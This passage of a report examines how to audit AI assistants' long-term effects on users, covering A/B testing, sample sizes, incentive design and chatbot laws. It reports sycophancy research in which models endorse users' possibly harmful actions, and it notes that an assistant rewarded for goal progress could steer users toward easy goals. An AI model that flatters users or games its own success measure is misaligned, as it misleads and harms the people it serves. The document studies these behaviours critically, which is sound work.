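*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important question is who sets the goal. It distinguishes "consented guidance", in which people authorize a system to help them live up to their own longer-term aims, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines those aims. On this view, an assistant that withholds a solution because Lena asked it to in September respects her choice, even if she is annoyed in October.

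Anderson and colleagues apply this to product design. They want companies to offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing, and to let users choose among a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks it through with them and a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain why it disagreed, and the user could overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) similarly compares a good assistant to a fiduciary, an adviser with a duty to put the client's interests first, who guides without acting as a moral authority.

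Choice also helps when users want different things. Suppose half of an app's users want coaching and gain 0.3 SD from a demanding version, while the other half want quick answers and lose 0.2 SD. Giving everyone the demanding version raises the average by 0.05 SD but leaves half the users worse off. Letting people choose raises the average by 0.15 SD and harms nobody, provided they know which group they belong to.

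Progress towards goals that users set themselves is hard to compare between people, and an assistant rewarded for it could suggest easy goals. The assistant can also change what people aim for. In the trial by Schimpf and colleagues, people were asked to set career goals, but 40% of the goals they set with the chatbot had nothing to do with their careers, compared with 11% with the written questions and 13% with no support.

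The researchers had told the chatbot to follow users' own priorities, so it may have uncovered what people cared about most. Consistent with this, users who set at least one goal outside work gave more personal reasons for their goals than users who set only career goals. But the trial can't show how many of them would have chosen the same goals without the conversation.

A fixed list of outcomes is easier to compare across versions and harder for an assistant to influence, but it fits some people badly. A novelist who spends a year alone finishing a book would score poorly on time with others, though she might call it the best year of her life.

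The two approaches can be combined. Users could choose a goal and a date before the help begins, and the company could judge the assistant by whether they reached the goal by that date. A short fixed list of harms that few people would choose, such as losing a skill they had said they wanted to keep, would set limits rather than targets.

Some limits would have to hold even when the user objects, because a user's goals don't account for other people. A man may want to win an argument with his sister, and an assistant that helps him will score well on his goal, his satisfaction and his willingness to return, even if this hurts his sister. Anderson and colleagues therefore propose constraints on harm to other people, which a survey of users would not measure.

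## Auditing an assistant's effect on its users

A developer that measures long-term outcomes can still choose which results to publish. Outsiders cannot check a claim such as "our assistant makes people less lonely" without evidence that only the developer currently has.

Auditors would start with the metrics the company used to choose between versions and how much weight each one carried. OpenAI has named some of its metrics, including automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat, which it treats as a proxy for how useful a model is. But a list of metrics without weights reveals little, because a company can measure users' loneliness and still decide every launch by the number of daily users.

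Outsiders would also need the results of past A/B tests, including tests of versions the company never released. If a company tests 20 changes that have no effect on users' mood, on average one will appear statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and the company could publish only that one.

Past tests probably didn't measure benefit, so an auditor also needs new randomized tests. The auditor could ask a company to run an A/B test for three months instead of two weeks and to survey both groups. The auditor would also need a way to reach people who had stopped using the assistant, since they may be the ones it served worst.

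### Tests of the model and tests on people

Developers can test a model's behaviour before release without users. Cheng and colleagues did this in their sycophancy research before running experiments with 2,405 people. Besides the Reddit disputes, they gave the 11 models 3,027 ordinary requests for advice and 6,560 statements about possibly harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than people did in response to the advice requests, and 47% of the time in response to the statements.

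These rates exclude replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. The typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 advice requests, so a model could have a high endorsement rate while rarely endorsing anything. An auditor should look at both the endorsement rate and how often the model gives a clear verdict.

A behaviour test can also miss the behaviour that matters. Most earlier sycophancy tests checked whether a model agreed with explicit claims, such as that Nice is the capital of France. A model could pass these tests and still flatter a user who says "I think I did something wrong" by disagreeing and telling them they did what was right for them.

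Behaviour tests are quick enough to run on every version and can show that a new model flatters more than the old one, but not how many users will believe the flattery or act on it. Experiments on people can measure that, and can also find harms that nobody thought to test for. For example, no test of ChatGPT's replies would have predicted that people would meet others more often after giving it up. But an experiment on people takes weeks, exposes some participants to the harm, and may not show which feature of the assistant caused it.

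### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to release a warmer version of its assistant, which it says will help people with their relationships. Before the test begins, the auditor registers the main outcome with a third party, such as whether users say after 12 weeks that they are satisfied with their relationships. The auditor also registers the method of analysis, the subgroups and the smallest effect worth detecting.

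The company then takes only users who had asked for personal advice before the test and randomly assigns them to the old or new version. The auditor checks that the groups were similar at the start in age, past use and satisfaction.

The earlier rule of thumb for sample size is a rounded version of this formula:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (effect size)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. If 70% of users are satisfied, 0.1 SD is a difference of about 4.6 percentage points. Detecting 0.1 SD takes about 1,570 people per group, and detecting 0.05 SD takes about 6,300. If a quarter drop out, the company has to recruit about 2,100 or 8,400 per group to end up with that many.

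A company that wanted to find no harm could run a small study. With 200 people per group, the margin of error is about 0.2 SD, so a harm larger than most of those in earlier sections could still produce a result of "no significant effect". With 1,570 per group, the margin is about 0.07 SD. The auditor should therefore publish the margin along with the result.

After 12 weeks, the auditor surveys everyone, whether or not they still use the assistant, and counts each person in the group they started in. Some won't answer. The auditor can pick 100 of these people at random from each group and try much harder to reach them, with phone calls and larger payments. In this invented example, everyone picked eventually replies.

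| | New version | Old version |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Answered the survey | 1,800 | 1,500 |
| Satisfied, among those who answered | 1,260 (70%) | 1,110 (74%) |
| Satisfied, among 100 who had not answered | 50 | 50 |
| Estimated satisfied, among everyone assigned | 1,360 (68%) | 1,360 (68%) |

The groups fared equally well, but from the survey alone the new version would appear to have done harm, because more of the dissatisfied users of the old version had stopped answering. Dropout can hide a real harm in the same way. Without the extra effort, the auditor could say only that the true difference was between 17.5 points in favor of the new version and 17.5 points against it, depending on how the missing people felt.

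Subgroup results need more people than the main result. To show that the effect on people who live alone differs by 0.1 SD from the effect on everyone else, the audit needs about 6,300 people in each study arm, even if half of users live alone. The auditor should treat a finding about any subgroup that wasn't in the registration as a hypothesis to test in the next study, such as the apparent benefit to young women of leaving Instagram.

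### Releases where return rose and benefit fell

A full audit covers one release. To learn how a company usually decides, an auditor can list every version the company tested and look for those where return rose but a measure of benefit fell. The table shows such a list for an invented tutoring company. The margin of error on the benefit measure is 0.07 SD.

| Change tested | Return after a week | Unaided test score | Released? |
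|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer tone | +1.2 points | −0.12 SD | Yes |
| Faster answers | +0.8 points | −0.02 SD | Yes |
| Memory of past chats | +1.5 points | Not measured | Yes |
| Hints before solutions | −0.9 points | +0.15 SD | No |

The warmer tone is the clearest warning. The drop of 0.02 SD with faster answers is well within the margin of error, so it is not evidence of harm. If a company tested 20 changes that had no effect on benefit, about ten would show a small drop by chance. The list should therefore give the size and margin of error of each effect rather than the number of drops.

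The rejected hints matter as much as the warmer tone the company released, because the company gave up a real improvement to protect its return rate. A list of releases would omit the hints. If most entries in the benefit column are "not measured", the company has little basis for claiming that its assistant helps people learn.

### What a bonus for return does to other work

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* explains why paying for the part of a job that is easy to measure can make people do the whole job worse. People divide their effort between tasks, and when one task is rewarded, they give up some of that reward by spending time on the others. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, has reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking.

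Suppose a product team divides its effort between work that raises return (a) and work that raises benefit (b). The team likes both kinds of work, but each makes the other more tiring. It chooses a and b to get the most from

8a + 8b + bonus − (½a² + ½b² + 0.6ab).

The company values each unit of work on return at 1 and each unit of work on benefit at 2.

| Bonus | Work on return | Work on benefit | Value to the company, before bonuses |
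|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 3.2 per unit of work on return | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 3.2 per unit of work on either | 7 | 7 | 21 |

With a bonus for return alone, the team works harder overall, yet the company gets less of what it wants and pays for it. If the company can't measure benefit, and risk is left aside, Holmström and Milgrom's formula gives

best bonus for return = 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2.

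A negative bonus for getting users to return is hardly practical, so the company should pay no bonus for it. The company does better still if it can also measure how much users benefit and reward both return and benefit, which gives it a commercial reason to take the measurements an auditor would ask for. However, long-term outcomes are noisy, so a large bonus for them would partly reward luck.

The 0.6 in the example represents how much the two kinds of work compete. If it were zero, a bonus for return would leave work on benefit unchanged. A team building a coding assistant may be close to this case, since fixing wrong answers raises both return and benefit, but a team tuning how an assistant responds to personal problems probably isn't.

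A launch rule can have the same effect as a bonus. If a company releases only versions that make users return more often, engineers who want their work released will look for changes that do this. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests assigning hard-to-measure and easily measured tasks to different people. For an AI company, this could mean a separate team that judges benefit and can stop a launch. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour even when A/B tests look good, which is a partial step towards this. That promise would be less effective if the people who could block a launch answered to a manager whose own target was daily users.

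### What developers publish

In May 2025, OpenAI said that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of its release process. That August, in the system card published with GPT-5, it reported that sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. In October, it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models.

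Anthropic reports sycophancy tests in its system cards. In October 2025 it also released Petri, a free tool that outsiders can use to run such tests on any model they can access, including other companies' models. This lets them check claims about a model's behaviour without the developer's help.

These figures describe how models reply and how users talk to them. Developers have also taken part in research that comes closer to answering the auditor's question, but the month-long ChatGPT trial did not compare an old version with a new one, and Meta's A/B test of heart reactions did not track how users fared afterward.

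### What authorities and researchers can demand

None of the main laws and inquiries requires a developer to show how its users fared compared with people who had another version or no assistant.

| Law or inquiry | Status in early December 2026 | Closest it comes to outcome data |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026, with annual reports from July 2027 | Number of referrals to crisis services |
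| California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Signed in September 2026, with most duties from July 2027 | Evaluations of harm to children, by methods the company chooses |
| EU Digital Services Act | Extra duties apply to ChatGPT by January 2027 | Assessment of risks to users' wellbeing |
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Reports of serious incidents |
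| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Opened in September 2025, with no published report | Whatever the companies already measure |

SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) limits the annual report to the number of crisis referrals and the company's protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. More referrals could mean that more users were in crisis, that the chatbot had more users, or that it had become better at detecting crises. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier draft would have required regular independent audits with public summaries.

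Adam's Law brings audits back, but only for chatbots that children can use. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. The law directly restricts several ways of getting users to return more often. Under the statute in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering children excessively, suggesting they need to return frequently, or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. Memory of past conversations and push notifications are off by default, and a child can chat for at most two hours a day unless a parent changes the limit.

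Companies must assess risks such as severe psychological harm before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. The first independent audits are due by January 2029, or before release for chatbots that come out later. Auditors will check whether the company had suitable policies and followed them, and describe how it tested its safeguards. It seems a company could meet these requirements with behaviour tests alone. The statute does specify one kind of test on people, but only to check whether children and parents can find and use the safety features.

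The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. The state's Attorney General will get a fuller summary and can obtain the confidential report for cause. An earlier version of the bill would have given qualified researchers anonymized audit data, according to another analysis for the California Legislature. Lawmakers also dropped an annual public report on the audits, according to drafts collected by CalMatters (2026).

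The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers more access to data. In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI must therefore assess and reduce risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing, among others, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must also undergo independent audits. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that approved researchers can request data to study these risks or judge OpenAI's response to them.

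A researcher could presumably use this right to ask for A/B test results that bear on loneliness or dependence, if the company has collected such data. But the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They argue that the chat function may still count as a related system whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If it doesn't, researchers may learn much more about how ChatGPT cites news sites than about how it advises people on their quarrels.

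The EU AI Act lets the Commission demand information from makers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Makers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health. These reports could reveal individual cases, but not a small rise in loneliness among millions of users. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. A regulator would want outcome data to prove such harm, but companies don't have to run the experiments that would produce the data.

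The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test the chatbots for negative effects before and after release. The answers could show which metrics the companies use to choose between chatbot versions, but so far only the agency has them. The FTC's October 2026 subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, described in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, are part of a separate investigation.

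### Privacy

Measuring how people fare means collecting sensitive information about them. SB 243 requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that they may have to monitor conversations and keep data about users' mental health to do so. An audit that follows people for months would also collect survey answers about their friendships and moods, and would need a way to contact them after they had stopped using the assistant.

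However, the audit described above doesn't need anyone's conversations. The auditor needs each person's survey answers, the version they had and a few facts about them from before the test, all under a code number. The company can deliver the surveys without seeing the answers, and the auditor can publish only group averages. People can agree at the start to be contacted later, even after they close their accounts.

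People who agree to months of surveys may differ from those who refuse. If the company asks for consent before it assigns users to versions, the groups will still be comparable, but the result may not apply to users who declined. Privacy is a stronger objection to collecting conversations to explain a harm, and an auditor could wait to collect them until there was survey evidence of harm.

### The cost to small developers

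Business groups have objected to the cost of Adam's Law. The American Innovators Network considers the burden on startups disproportionate, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Ambrose (2026) warns in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety could produce a patchwork of rules that is hard to comply with and still fails to protect children.

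The startups are partly right. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD takes 1,570 people per group whether a company has 5,000 users or 500 million. If a company recruits enough people to allow for a quarter dropping out and pays each of them $30, the payments alone would come to about $126,000. That is trivial for OpenAI, but for a startup it is perhaps one employee's salary for a year, and the startup may not have enough users.

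Adam's Law exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from audits until 2032, though not from risk assessments. The exemption protects startups, but revenue is a poor guide to risk. A companion app with 2 million devoted subscribers paying $10 a month would earn $240 million a year and be exempt from the audits.

Small companies could instead look only for large harms, since detecting an effect of 0.3 SD takes about 175 people per group. They could also share the cost of a study with the makers of similar apps. Relying on an audit by the company that supplies the underlying model would be cheaper still, but less safe, because small developers write their own instructions for the model. The sycophantic and neutral assistants in the three-week advice trial shared one model and differed mainly in their instructions.
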